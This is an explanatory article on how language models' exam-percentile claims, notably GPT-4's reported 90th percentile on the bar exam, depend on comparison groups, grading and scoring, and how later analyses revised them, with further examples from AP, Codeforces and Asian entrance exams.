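# How AI exam-percentile claims are revised, and what the revisions teach capability forecasting

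## What an exam percentile is and how a language model gets one

Since 2023, developers of language models (AI systems that learn from very large bodies of text and produce text in reply) have often measured a model's ability by giving it an exam written for people. They usually publish the result as a percentile, the share of a named group of people who scored lower. In the best-known case, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. Researchers later revised several such figures after re-examining the comparison group, the grading, the overlap between exam and training data, or the separate parts of the exam. How these figures are calculated matters because forecasters and risk assessors treat them as evidence of how models compare with people.

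A percentile has meaning only relative to a reference population, the group of people whose scores supply the ranking. The College Board, which runs the SAT, a US college admission exam, publishes percentiles for two such populations. Its *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* puts a total score of 1400 out of 1600 at the 97th percentile among all US students in the last two years of high school, but at the 93rd among recent graduates who took the SAT. The College Board also counts people who scored "equal to or lower than" a given score, whereas the definition above counts only those below it. The two definitions give nearly the same percentile on an exam with many possible scores, but can give very different ones on an exam with only five.

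Examiners rarely rank people by raw marks, because one sitting of an exam may be harder than another. They convert the marks to a scaled score, which puts different sittings on the same scale. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the Uniform Bar Exam used in many US states, describes the procedure for the multiple-choice half (the MBE) in *How is the MBE Scored?*. A statistical adjustment called equating corrects for differences in difficulty between sittings, and the scaled score lies between about 40 and 200. The essay half has its own 200-point scale, and the two halves add up to a total out of 400.

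### From a score to a percentile

Where an exam board publishes a full table of results, anyone can look a percentile up. The NCBE releases no official percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, as Martínez pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). An analyst can still estimate one from the mean score and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean (formally, the square root of the average squared distance from it). Scores on large standardized exams tend to follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. On that assumption:

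percentile = Φ((score − mean) / standard deviation)

The fraction converts a score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean. Φ (capital phi) is the share of the area under the bell curve to the left of that point, which is the share of people with lower scores. Φ is 0.50 at the mean, 0.84 one standard deviation above it, and 0.977 two standard deviations above it.

Martínez estimates, for example, that people taking the bar exam for the first time score 287.6 on average. In his table, a score of 270 is at the 31st percentile. On a bell curve, 31% of scores are more than 0.496 standard deviations below the mean, so the standard deviation is about (270 − 287.6) / (−0.496) = 35.5. A score of 330 is then 42.4 / 35.5 = 1.19 standard deviations above the mean. 88% of the curve lies below that point, so a candidate with 330 points is at the 88th percentile.

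The same figures show that percentiles are not evenly spaced along the score scale. Ten extra points are always 0.28 of a standard deviation. They raise someone at the mean from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, because many people score in that range, but they raise someone at the 97.7th percentile only to about the 98.9th. Going from the 50th percentile to the 90th takes about 45 points, and going from the 90th to the 99th takes another 37, although the first step covers 40 percentile points and the second covers 9.

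An early test on the plastic surgery in-service exam, which doctors training in that specialty take every year, shows how much percentiles can magnify a difference in scores. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, answered 51% of the questions on the 2021 exam correctly, and that GPT-4's estimated score was 78%. Among 1,255 trainees, that was a jump from the 3rd percentile to the 97th. If the trainees' scores were roughly normal, their standard deviation was only about 7 percentage points, so each extra percentage point near the middle added more than five percentile points. Answering every remaining question correctly would have raised GPT-4 by at most three percentile points. Readers therefore can't judge a gain in ability from a gain in percentiles unless they also know where in the distribution it occurred.

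### The chain from questions to percentile

To produce any published percentile for a model, someone chooses the questions, gets the model's answers, marks them, converts the marks to a scaled score, picks a reference population and reads off the percentile. A mistake at any step carries through to the percentile, and it can grow if the score falls in the steep middle of the curve.

OpenAI took its questions from the most recent publicly available official past papers, or from practice exams in commercial study books. A practice paper may be easier or harder than the real exam. Old papers also carry a risk of contamination, which means that the test questions or close copies of them are in the model's training data. Testers who wait for a new exam avoid most of that risk, but they may not be able to get the complete official paper. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 gave eight models the 2026 Chinese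 university entrance exam (*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026). Its testers had to piece the questions together from versions circulating online, and they used another province's geography paper because they could not get the full version of the original.

Testers must choose the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time used to get a model's best performance. These choices, which no human candidate faces, are called elicitation. For most multiple-choice sections, OpenAI refined its method on one exam, then ran a second, held-back exam once for the final score. Its prompts included worked answers from a similar exam. OpenAI ran each essay question once. When a bug cut the model's responses short on two mathematics contests, OpenAI fixed it and ran them again. The multiple-choice and written answers came from versions of GPT-4 about a week apart, so one exam total could combine two slightly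 different models. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, GPT-4 scored 163 with image input (about the 80th percentile) and 157 without it (about the 62nd).

Grading essays takes judgment, unlike multiple-choice answers, which can be checked against a key. OpenAI hired one or two contractors with relevant experience to grade the essays in which writing quality counted, and it graded the more technical answers against official rubrics. The newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) had two experienced teachers grade without knowing which model had written what. A grader who is lenient or lacks the exam board's training can change the score, and near the middle of the bar exam's score distribution, ten extra points raise the result by eleven percentile points.

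The exam board converts raw scores to scaled scores, and an outside tester has to imitate that conversion. For the SAT, OpenAI used a chart from an official sample test that a preparation website had republished. For Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US high-school students take in college-level subjects, it used calculators from a study site. Those calculators followed scoring guidelines from 2019–2020, although the written questions came from 2022. For the GRE, it multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so 82.5% correct gives a score of 163. A fixed formula like this doesn't adjust for an unusually hard or easy version of the exam, as equating is meant to do.

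A percentile also depends on who the model is compared with. The comparison group may be self-selected, or consist mostly of candidates who have already failed once. GPT-4's bar exam result fell to about the 62nd percentile when Martínez compared it with first-time candidates. The group may also have taken a different version of the exam. The organisers of two US mathematics contests had not yet published the 2022 results when OpenAI needed them, so OpenAI used two sets of results from November 2021 and reported the widest percentile range those results allowed.

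When looking up the percentile, the last step, the tester has to decide whether to count people who tied with the model along with those who scored lower. If many people share the model's score, reporting a range instead of a single number makes the effect of that decision visible.

### The table OpenAI published for GPT-4

OpenAI's March 2023 results covered more than thirty exams and contest sets. The selection below includes the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and Codeforces, a website for programming contests.

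| Exam | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | about 90th | about 10th |
| LSAT | 163 | about 88th | about 40th |
| GRE Verbal | 169 / 170 | about 99th | about 63rd |
| GRE Quantitative | 163 / 170 | about 80th | about 25th |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 85th–100th | 62nd–85th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 43rd–59th | 0th–7th |
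| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces | rating 392 | below 5th | below 5th |

The AP results are ranges because AP exams have only five possible final scores, and many students share each one. According to College Board's *2022 AP Score Distributions*, 7.9% of students in English Literature got a 1 and 14.1% got a 2. A 2 is therefore higher than 7.9% of students' scores and equal to or higher than 22.0% of them, which gives the 8th to 22nd percentile. In Biology, 15.0% got the top score, so a 5 covers the 85th to 100th percentile. The lower end of each range uses the "below" definition of a percentile, and the upper end uses the College Board's "equal to or lower" definition. OpenAI's chart of the results plots the lower end, so a 5 in Biology appears there as the 85th percentile.

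These ranges depend on the students as much as on the model. GPT-4 got a 4 in both Calculus BC and Chemistry. That put it in the 71st to 88th percentile in Chemistry, but close to the middle in Calculus BC, where 41.2% of students got a 5. The ranges also change from year to year. In May 2025, 10.0% of AP English Literature students got a 1 and 15.9% got a 2, according to College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition Student Score Distributions* (2025). The 2 that GPT-4 received in 2023 would now cover roughly the 10th to the 26th percentile.

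Unlike the other entries, the Codeforces rating comes from a simulation. Codeforces gives each competitor an Elo rating, a measure of strength computed from results against rated opponents or problems. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on ten recent contests with ten attempts at each problem, simulated each contest 100 times, and averaged the resulting ratings. In about half of the simulations, GPT-4 solved no problems and got a rating of zero. Its rating in its best single contest was around 1300. The average of 392 fairly reflects how unreliable GPT-4 was at contest programming, but it is a poor measure of how well the model could perform at its best.

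Several of GPT-4's low results were on exams with a large writing component, and it did no better than its predecessor on GRE Writing or English Literature. This makes its bar exam result near the 90th percentile surprising, because half of the bar exam consists of essays. OpenAI cited published score distributions for most of its percentiles, but none for the bar exam.

### When models reach the top of the scale

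The 2023 table is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, the day after South Korea's university entrance exam, a newspaper reporter gave the new papers to three AI services. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, correctly answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions. It took less than five minutes by its own estimate, as Jung Min-ho (2026) reported in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*. The free version of Perplexity got 71 of the 74 questions right and left two blank because it could not read their graphics. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The reporter standardized neither the settings nor the use of tools (Claude checked two answers by running code), so the results are weak evidence for ranking the three. Claude's perfect score is harder to attribute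 to memorized answers, since the papers were a day old.

A broadcaster's test of the Korean-language paper was similar. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 56 questions correctly in about two minutes, according to 김 (2026), in *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다*. Human candidates get 80 minutes and answer only 45 questions, because they choose one of two optional parts, while the model did both. The free ChatGPT scored 76 points, which the broadcaster converted to a grade 3 using the previous year's standard. 김 noted that this was not a grade on the 2026 exam, because grades depend on how that year's candidates perform. Nobody can compute a proper percentile for any of these scores until the official results are released, which is due on 11 December 2026.

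The official results will add little to what is known about the perfect scores. Jung Da-hyun (2026) reported in *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* that at least three students are also believed to have answered every question correctly. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a perfect score. Every perfect score, human or machine, is then at the 99.9th percentile. If the next year's exam is harder and only one candidate in ten thousand gets a perfect score, the same model rises to the 99.99th percentile by scoring perfectly again, without having improved. The percentile of a perfect score measures how rare perfect scores are among people and gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. Published tables often don't show even that rarity precisely. The College Board's national column lists "99+" for every SAT total from 1520 to 1600.

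A percentile also doesn't show how far a score exceeds the best one in the comparison group. In spring 2026 the Japanese company LifePrompt had ChatGPT sit the University of Tokyo's entrance exams. In science it scored 503 points out of 550, against 453 for the best human candidate, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). A model with 454 points would have had the same percentile.

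A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, and Japan's nationwide Common Test is close to that point. On the subjects that applicants to one University of Tokyo programme usually take, ChatGPT got 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, with search engines blocked, according to the Philippine news site Inquirer. Only 9 points were left to gain after 2025, so the drop in the yearly gain from 25 points to 6 need not mean that progress slowed. The share of marks lost fell from 34% to 9%, or to roughly a quarter of its earlier level, and then to 3%, a third of the 2025 level. The 2026 model got full marks in nine of 15 subjects, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026), and no later model can improve on those scores. A harder exam leaves more room for improvement, though perhaps not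 for long. In July 2026 two Chinese companies reported full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

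## The bar exam claim checked from start to finish

OpenAI credited collaborators at Casetext, a legal AI company, and at CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, with running GPT-4's bar exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. The model answered 200 official multiple-choice questions from a practice exam and the written part of the July 2022 exam, which has six essay questions and two longer exercises in which candidates write a legal memo from a file of documents. GPT-4 got 157 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 297 out of 400. OpenAI reported a total of 298, with one more point on the multiple-choice half.

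### Where the 90th percentile came from

The draft that Katz and his co-authors released in March 2023 focused on GPT-4's score in points. They mentioned its percentile only in a footnote, which said the score was "approaching the 90th percentile" based on a chart from a recent sitting that they described as generally available online. OpenAI turned this into "the top 10% of test takers" and repeated it on its website and in its technical report without citing a source. The press put the percentile in headlines, such as ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

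The NCBE publishes no percentiles for the exam, so any chart online is a stand-in. Illinois ran its own, similar exam until 2019 and published percentiles for it. JD Advising's *UBE Percentiles*, a page for bar candidates, recommends the Illinois chart as the closest substitute the company could find. It adds that the numbers don't change drastically between sittings, which is true from one July to the next but not from July to February. For example, a multiple-choice score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and at the 73rd in February 2019, according to a tutor's blog post, *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019).

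Candidates who fail in July can try again in February, so the February group includes many people who have already failed. Martínez notes that in Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers, with 35% passing in Illinois in February 2023 compared with 62%. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart and about 282 in July.

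On the February chart, 290 points is the 85th percentile and 300 is the 90th, so GPT-4's 297 is at about the 88th or 89th, which fits "approaching the 90th". On the July 2018 chart, 290 is the 59th percentile and 300 is the 70th, so 297 is at about the 68th. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) confirms that the original researchers used the February 2019 sitting.

### The result against four groups

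Martínez compared GPT-4 with July candidates, with first-timers, and with first-timers who passed. He took the scores OpenAI had reported as given.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

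The two Illinois rows come from published charts. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate the distribution. According to the NCBE, first-timers average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half. States put written answers on a scale with about the same mean and spread, so he doubled that figure to get an average total of 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from the pass mark and first-time pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates. The value of about 35.5 found earlier from his table implies that roughly 27% of New York's first-timers fell short of its pass mark of 266. For GPT-4:

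(298 − 287.6) / 35.5 = 0.29

About 61.5% of a bell curve lies below that point, which Martínez reports as the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That removed the bottom 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 had beaten 62% of all first-timers, including the 31% he removed. It therefore beat 31 out of every 69 who remained, or 45% of those who passed.

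However, Martínez gives the 48th percentile for this group in his abstract and discussion. His conversion table matches that percentile to a score of 300, not 298. The number is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract gives it alongside the 63rd percentile among first-timers. For that version, Martínez took the standard deviation from Illinois data, and a standard deviation of about 31.5 produces both percentiles for a score of 298. The difference is small, but many readers saw only the abstract.

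The percentiles for each half come from the same method, with a standard deviation of about 17.7. The written score of 140 is 3.8 points below the first-timers' average, which puts it at the 42nd percentile. The multiple-choice score of 158 is 14.2 points above the average for that half, at the 79th percentile. To compare each score with those of people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who had scored below 135 on that half. But candidates don't have to reach 135 on both halves, so someone with 150 on multiple choice and 125 on the written half has 275 points and passes in most states.

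Martínez concedes that this shortcut is unrealistic but expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out, which they probably don't. Suppose the correlation between the halves is 0.7 (at 1, a candidate's score on one half would fully determine the score on the other). If the mean and spread of each half stay as he estimated them, GPT-4's written score rises from the 15th percentile among passers to about the 20th, while its multiple-choice score stays near the 70th. The written score rises because the shortcut leaves out candidates with weak essays who pass on the strength of their multiple-choice answers. GPT-4's written answers were still well below the typical passer's, but "15th" is too precise and probably somewhat low.

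The 45th percentile for the whole exam also depends on the assumed pass mark and standard deviation. It rises to the 47th with New York's pass mark of 266 instead of 270, and to about the 51st with 260, the lowest mark in use. The standard deviation matters more. Martínez estimated it from a national average of 287.6 and New York's pass rate, but New York's candidates may have a different average. Katz and colleagues put first-time failures at roughly one in five. If only 20% of first-timers scored below 266, the standard deviation would be about 25.7, and GPT-4 would be at the 66th percentile among first-timers and about the 55th among passers. It is therefore uncertain whether GPT-4 beat the typical passer, but it was not close to the 90th percentile among first-timers under any of these assumptions.

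These percentiles may also overstate how well the model compares with human candidates. Candidates gain little from a score above the pass mark, so many may stop preparing once they expect to pass. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares them to recruits who need to run a seven-minute mile and don't train to run it any faster. If he is right, scores in the upper half of the distribution understate what those candidates could do.

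### Repeating the multiple-choice half

Martínez also checked the score itself. He bought the official questions and followed the original procedure, in which the model ranks its three best answers, with or without a justification. He ran GPT-4 five times with each of the two prompts at each of five temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). GPT-4 got 75.6% right over these 50 runs, compared with 75.7% over the original 18 runs. Neither the temperature nor the prompt made a significant difference.

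Those two prompts were very similar, so he tried a wider range. The minimal prompt contained only "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and the answer choices. The tailored version used the best settings from the earlier runs and added several sample questions with worked answers. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with the minimal prompt and 79.5% with the tailored one. These results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164, or the 48th and 82nd percentiles among passers.

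An 8.6-point difference in accuracy moved the model by 34 percentile points. The effect on the whole exam is smaller. With the written half fixed at 140, the totals are 290 and 304, or about the 53rd and 68th percentiles among first-time test takers.

The tailored result corrects the score in GPT-4's favour, although news reports about the paper rarely mention it. Katz and colleagues had averaged over their settings instead of picking the best one, and they expected better prompts to improve the result. Their 157 is a fair estimate of what a user with a sensible prompt would have got, but the model could do better. Someone who wants to know what GPT-4 could do should start from 164, and should still compare it with July candidates or first-timers.

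### The written half

The written score is much less certain, because two of the paper's authors assigned it themselves. One was a tenured law professor and the other a lawyer licensed in several states. They read GPT-4's answers, discussed each one, and settled on an average of 4.2 marks out of 6 for both the essays and the memo exercises. Martínez lists several ways in which their procedure differed from real bar grading:

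- Official graders work from detailed guidelines and a point sheet for each question. The authors compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose own marks are unknown. Maryland's examiners say only that the people who wrote them passed.
- Official graders are trained for the task. The authors reported no experience of bar grading.
- Official graders first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what each mark means. The authors knew that they were grading GPT-4.

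The authors acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official process. They tried to be conservative and sent samples, without identifying the writer, to other lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher. This gives some protection against favouritism, but the outside lawyers saw only selected samples and had no official rubric either. Even experts can grade inconsistently without one. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of legal grading, describes a 1968 experiment in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

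GPT-4 also received each part of a question separately, lightly reworded into a complete sentence, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Human candidates get all the parts at once. Nobody has published a comparison of marks with and without this help.

The conversion from marks to points is another problem. The published numbers fit a simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70% and 70% of 200 points is 140. States instead adjust written marks to the performance of their own candidates, so 4.2 would be above average where candidates typically get 3.5 and below average where they typically get 4.5. Telling whether 140 is too high or too low would require knowing what July 2022 candidates got on the same questions.

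Small grading errors can change the percentile a lot. On the proportional scale, an average error of half a mark changes the total by almost 17 points. If the graders were too generous by that much, GPT-4's total should have been about 281, the 43rd percentile among first-timers. If they were too harsh by that much, it should have been about 315, the 78th. Having eight answers partly cancels random errors, but not a general tendency to be lenient or strict.

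Martínez illustrates the same sensitivity with the written half of the exam. If GPT-4 had scored nine points lower on that half, he writes, it would have dropped to the 31st percentile among July candidates, the 24th among first-timers, and below the 5th among lawyers. These percentiles are easy to misread because they cover the written half alone. GPT-4's total score would have been 289, still at about the 52nd percentile among first-timers and the 30th among those who passed.

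### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, who had probably learned more than later law students.

GPT-4 needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile among July candidates, so its written answers would have had to average almost 4.9 marks instead of 4.2. Among first-timers it needed about 333 points, or an average of 5.25. The highest mark any of its answers received was 5.0, for the essay on evidence law. For low essay marks to explain the shortfall, the grading would have to have been very harsh on nearly every question.

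The pandemic argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is too small to put GPT-4's score of 298 at the 90th percentile. In July 2026 the average multiple-choice score was 140.7, down from 142.4 a year earlier (NCBE, 2026). Doubling the 2026 figure gives an average total of 281.4 for everyone who took the exam that month, including repeaters. With the standard deviation of 35.5, a 298 would be at the 68th percentile in that group. The average total would have to fall to about 252 for the same score to reach the 90th.

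Neither argument justifies comparing GPT-4 with a February group, which is the main point in dispute. The two researchers promised to clear up "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in their final version, published in April 2024. In its main text, they cite Martínez and give no percentile for the whole exam. They compare GPT-4's 75.7% on multiple choice with a human average of 68%, and its score in each subject with that of students on the NCBE's study platform. GPT-4 beat those students in five of seven subjects, with its best result in contracts (88.1% against 70%), and did worse than they did in constitutional law and torts.

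### What survived, and what readers were told

Martínez did not dispute that GPT-4 had passed. Its score of 297 is above every passing score in use, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. GPT-4 would have missed the usual passing score of 270 only if its written answers deserved an average below about 3.4 marks, which would mean the graders were too generous by an average of 0.8 of a mark. That is possible, given how they graded, but the outside lawyers' marks make it unlikely.

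GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 also remained after the revisions. Katz and colleagues gave the older model, which they tested as ChatGPT, 213 points, 84 fewer than GPT-4. That gap is about 2.4 standard deviations, and nearly half of it comes from the multiple-choice section, where grading isn't in doubt. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile among first-time takers, compared with OpenAI's figure of about the 10th. Using this better comparison group lowered both models' percentiles and reduced the gain from 80 percentile points to 60.

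Many accounts of the correction introduced new errors. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported the model's percentiles among people who passed, 48th overall and 15th on essays, as its percentiles among first-time takers. It also applied Martínez's nine-point example to the model's overall score. Asked for a response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed Live Science to the line in the technical report that credits the collaborators.

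EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025) correctly quotes Martínez's results for passers, including the 45th percentile overall, but then uses the 15th percentile for the written half to conclude that GPT-4 was in the bottom 15% instead of the top 10%. The 15th percentile covers only GPT-4's weaker half of the exam and compares it only with people who passed, while the top-10% claim was about the whole exam and all candidates. An academic paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), puts the corrected figure at the 40th to 60th percentile and attributes it to the "official score distribution", which has never been published. That range also excludes the 68th percentile among July candidates and the 62nd among first-timers.

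Tech Brew (2024) reported the 69th percentile for July, close to Martínez's figures. He wrote "below the 69th" in his abstract and gave the 68th in his table. The original claim is still in circulation. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* lists GPT-4 as the leader, and the only model, with a "score" of 0.900. That number is the disputed percentile. GPT-4's actual score was 298 out of 400, or 0.745.

### Later models on US bar questions

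Models from late 2025 do far better than GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 got 93.5% right on the NCBE's 200-question practice exam, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 92% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. The company's own product, DescrybeLM, answered every question correctly. GPT-4's 75.7% is a reasonable point of comparison because Katz and colleagues used an NCBE practice exam of the same name.

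No one has published percentiles for these results, but Martínez's figures allow a rough estimate. In his prompt test, each extra percentage point of accuracy corresponded to about 1.6 scaled points. At that rate, 88.5% correct is about 179 points and 93.5% is about 187, which are at about the 97th and 99th percentiles among first-time test-takers. These estimates for the multiple-choice half are higher than the percentile wrongly claimed for GPT-4's whole exam in 2023, less than three years earlier.

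Descrybe sells the product that scored 100%, so that score should be treated with caution, but the company had no obvious motive to inflate its competitors' scores. The practice exam has been on sale for years, and Descrybe says it can't rule out that the questions were in the training data of any of the systems, including its own. Some real gain is still very likely, since the same weakness applies to GPT-4's result on questions of the same kind. The three general-purpose models gave 52 wrong answers between them, and in 49 cases the explanation showed no sign of doubt. There was only one question that all three got wrong.

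There is much less evidence on the written half. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of small models, leaves out the essays because expert grading would have taken too much time and money. The closest recent evidence comes from law school finals. At the University of Maryland, professors graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in 2025 and gave it marks from B to A+, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. When they repeated the experiment in 2026, the newer GPT-5.5 did no better and possibly worse. Marks that already reach A+ leave little room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence of a plateau. But o3's marks are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models still write worse legal essays than most people who pass the bar.

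A new test of the written half would have to account for a change in the exam. Ten jurisdictions used the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination in July 2026, and the old exam is due to end in February 2028, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*. Two graders independently score each written answer on the new exam, as Nagl notes, and an outside tester could copy this procedure. Scores run from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing them with scores on the old 400-point scale. A tester therefore can't use the Illinois charts or Martínez's table to convert a NextGen score into a percentile.

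## Choosing the people a model is compared with

GPT-4's bar exam score landed anywhere from the 45th to about the 90th percentile, depending on which candidates analysts counted. No single group is right for every purpose, but some groups fit a given question and others don't. A reader who wants to check a percentile, or replace a bad one, can work through five steps:

1. State the question in terms of people. "Is the model good at law?" has no reference population. "Would it outscore a typical graduate taking the bar exam for the first time?" has one.
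2. Pick the group in the question before looking up where the model would land. Otherwise it is tempting to stop at the first chart with an impressive result, or an embarrassing one.
3. Find that group's score distribution, for the same exam and a similar date. If nobody has published one, estimate it from a mean and a standard deviation and label the result as an estimate.
4. Recompute the percentile from the model's score.
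5. Repeat this for any other group that a sensible person might have picked, and report the range with the name of each group attached.

Both ends of the range in step 5 can be exact because they describe different groups of people, so the range is not a margin of error. It should leave out groups that don't fit the question, such as February bar candidates when the comparison is with new lawyers.

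### What each group can show

Everyone who took the exam is the natural comparison group for estimating how the exam board would have ranked the model. But the mix of people can change between sittings, as it does on the bar exam. First-time candidates are a steadier group, and a better one for comparing the model with people who have had the usual training and are trying to pass, although some of these candidates will never pass.

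A comparison between a model and new members of a profession should include only people who passed the exam. The calculation that gave GPT-4's percentile among passers works for any exam. If a share f of candidates failed and the model beat a share p of all candidates, it beat (p − f) / (1 − f) of those who passed. On an exam that 20% fail, a model at the 90th percentile drops only to the 87.5th, but a model at the 50th drops to the 37.5th. The choice between all candidates and passers therefore matters most for middling results.

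Most readers have working professionals in mind, but exam boards have almost no data on them. Lawyers and doctors rarely retake their licensing exams, so their scores show what they knew when they qualified, after months of study. To compare a model with working professionals, someone has to recruit some and test them. After ten years of practice, many would probably do worse on the exam and better at the job, so a model that beats them on the exam may look stronger than it is at their work.

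Comparing a model with top competitors helps show whether it is near the limit of human ability. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for the best school-age programmers. Like the human contestants, the system had ten hours and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's account of the work. In simulated contests on Codeforces, which is open to anyone, OpenAI placed the same system at the 98th percentile. The problems were also different, so the IOI's stronger field may explain only part of the gap. Both results describe o1-ioi fairly, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of its ability.

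### One Codeforces rating, two percentiles

A model's Codeforces rating can be compared with a different group of people without changing the rating itself. In 2023, OpenAI placed GPT-4's rating of 392 below the 5th percentile. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a percentile table based on the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024, in which a rating of 391 is at the 11th percentile.

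The two figures are about 20 months apart, so the site's users could have changed. The ratings in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) provide a better test because they appeared only two months before Quan and colleagues collected their data. The last column shows where those ratings fall in Quan and colleagues' table.

| Model | Rating | Percentile from OpenAI, September 2024 | Percentile among all users, November 2024 |
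|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 92nd |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | 95th |

A difference in who is counted can move GPT-4o up by 20 percentile points while leaving o1-preview almost where it was, which two months of ordinary change can't plausibly do. New Codeforces accounts start at zero and climb over their first contests, so people who try the site once and leave keep a low rating. They are probably why the 1st to 12th percentiles in Quan and colleagues' table all lie between 348 and 401 points. Counting these people adds a large group below GPT-4o but makes much less difference to o1-preview, which already outranks most regular competitors.

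OpenAI didn't name its comparison group in 2023 or in September 2024. Its 2025 paper refers to the Codeforces leaderboard of active participants. That leaderboard covers only people who competed in the previous six months, and its totals differ from the data available through the site's API (pani.natalia, 2025, *Codeforces users with high rating are more engaged in community life*). Analysts can therefore get different populations from different parts of the same website.

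A chart by the Codeforces user 123gjweq2 from March 2024 allows a check. It covers 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and had entered at least six contests. Their mean rating was 1205, with a standard deviation of 378. For o1:

(1673 − 1205) / 378 = 1.24

About 89% of a bell curve lies below that point, which matches OpenAI's percentile. The same method puts GPT-4o at the 15th percentile, much closer to OpenAI's 11th than to the 31st. The method is rough because the ratings don't follow a bell curve exactly (the median was 1143, well below the mean), but the results suggest that OpenAI was counting active users or a very similar group.

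GPT-4's rating of 392 is 2.15 standard deviations below the mean of those active users, which puts it at about the 2nd percentile. "Below 5th" would still have been a fair description of its rank among active users a year later. The 11th percentile is also correct, among everyone with a rating. The difference between the groups is enough to explain the gap between the two figures, without any change in the site over time.

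Codeforces used to start new accounts at a high rating, so percentiles from before and after it stopped doing so aren't comparable. To measure the effect of a change like this, an analyst would need charts of the same group at two dates. The 2023 and 2024 charts of active users come close, but the 2023 chart required five contests instead of six.

The rating itself is also uncertain. In Quan and colleagues' tests, most models' ratings varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. If GPT-4's results varied as much, its average over ten contests had a standard error of roughly 95 to 160 points. Even the smaller error spans a range from below the 1st percentile to the 15th in the table of all users, which is too wide to distinguish "below 5th" from "11th".

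Mixing percentiles from the two populations causes worse mistakes than using either population alone. Quan and colleagues gave a November 2024 version of GPT-4o a rating of 668, 140 points lower than OpenAI's figure for the model, but placed it at the 22nd percentile, twice as high as the one OpenAI reported. They also placed o1-mini, a smaller model with a rating of 1578, at the 89th percentile, where OpenAI had placed the full o1 with a rating of 1673. A chart that combined percentiles from both sources would show GPT-4o improving as its rating fell, and o1-mini level with o1.

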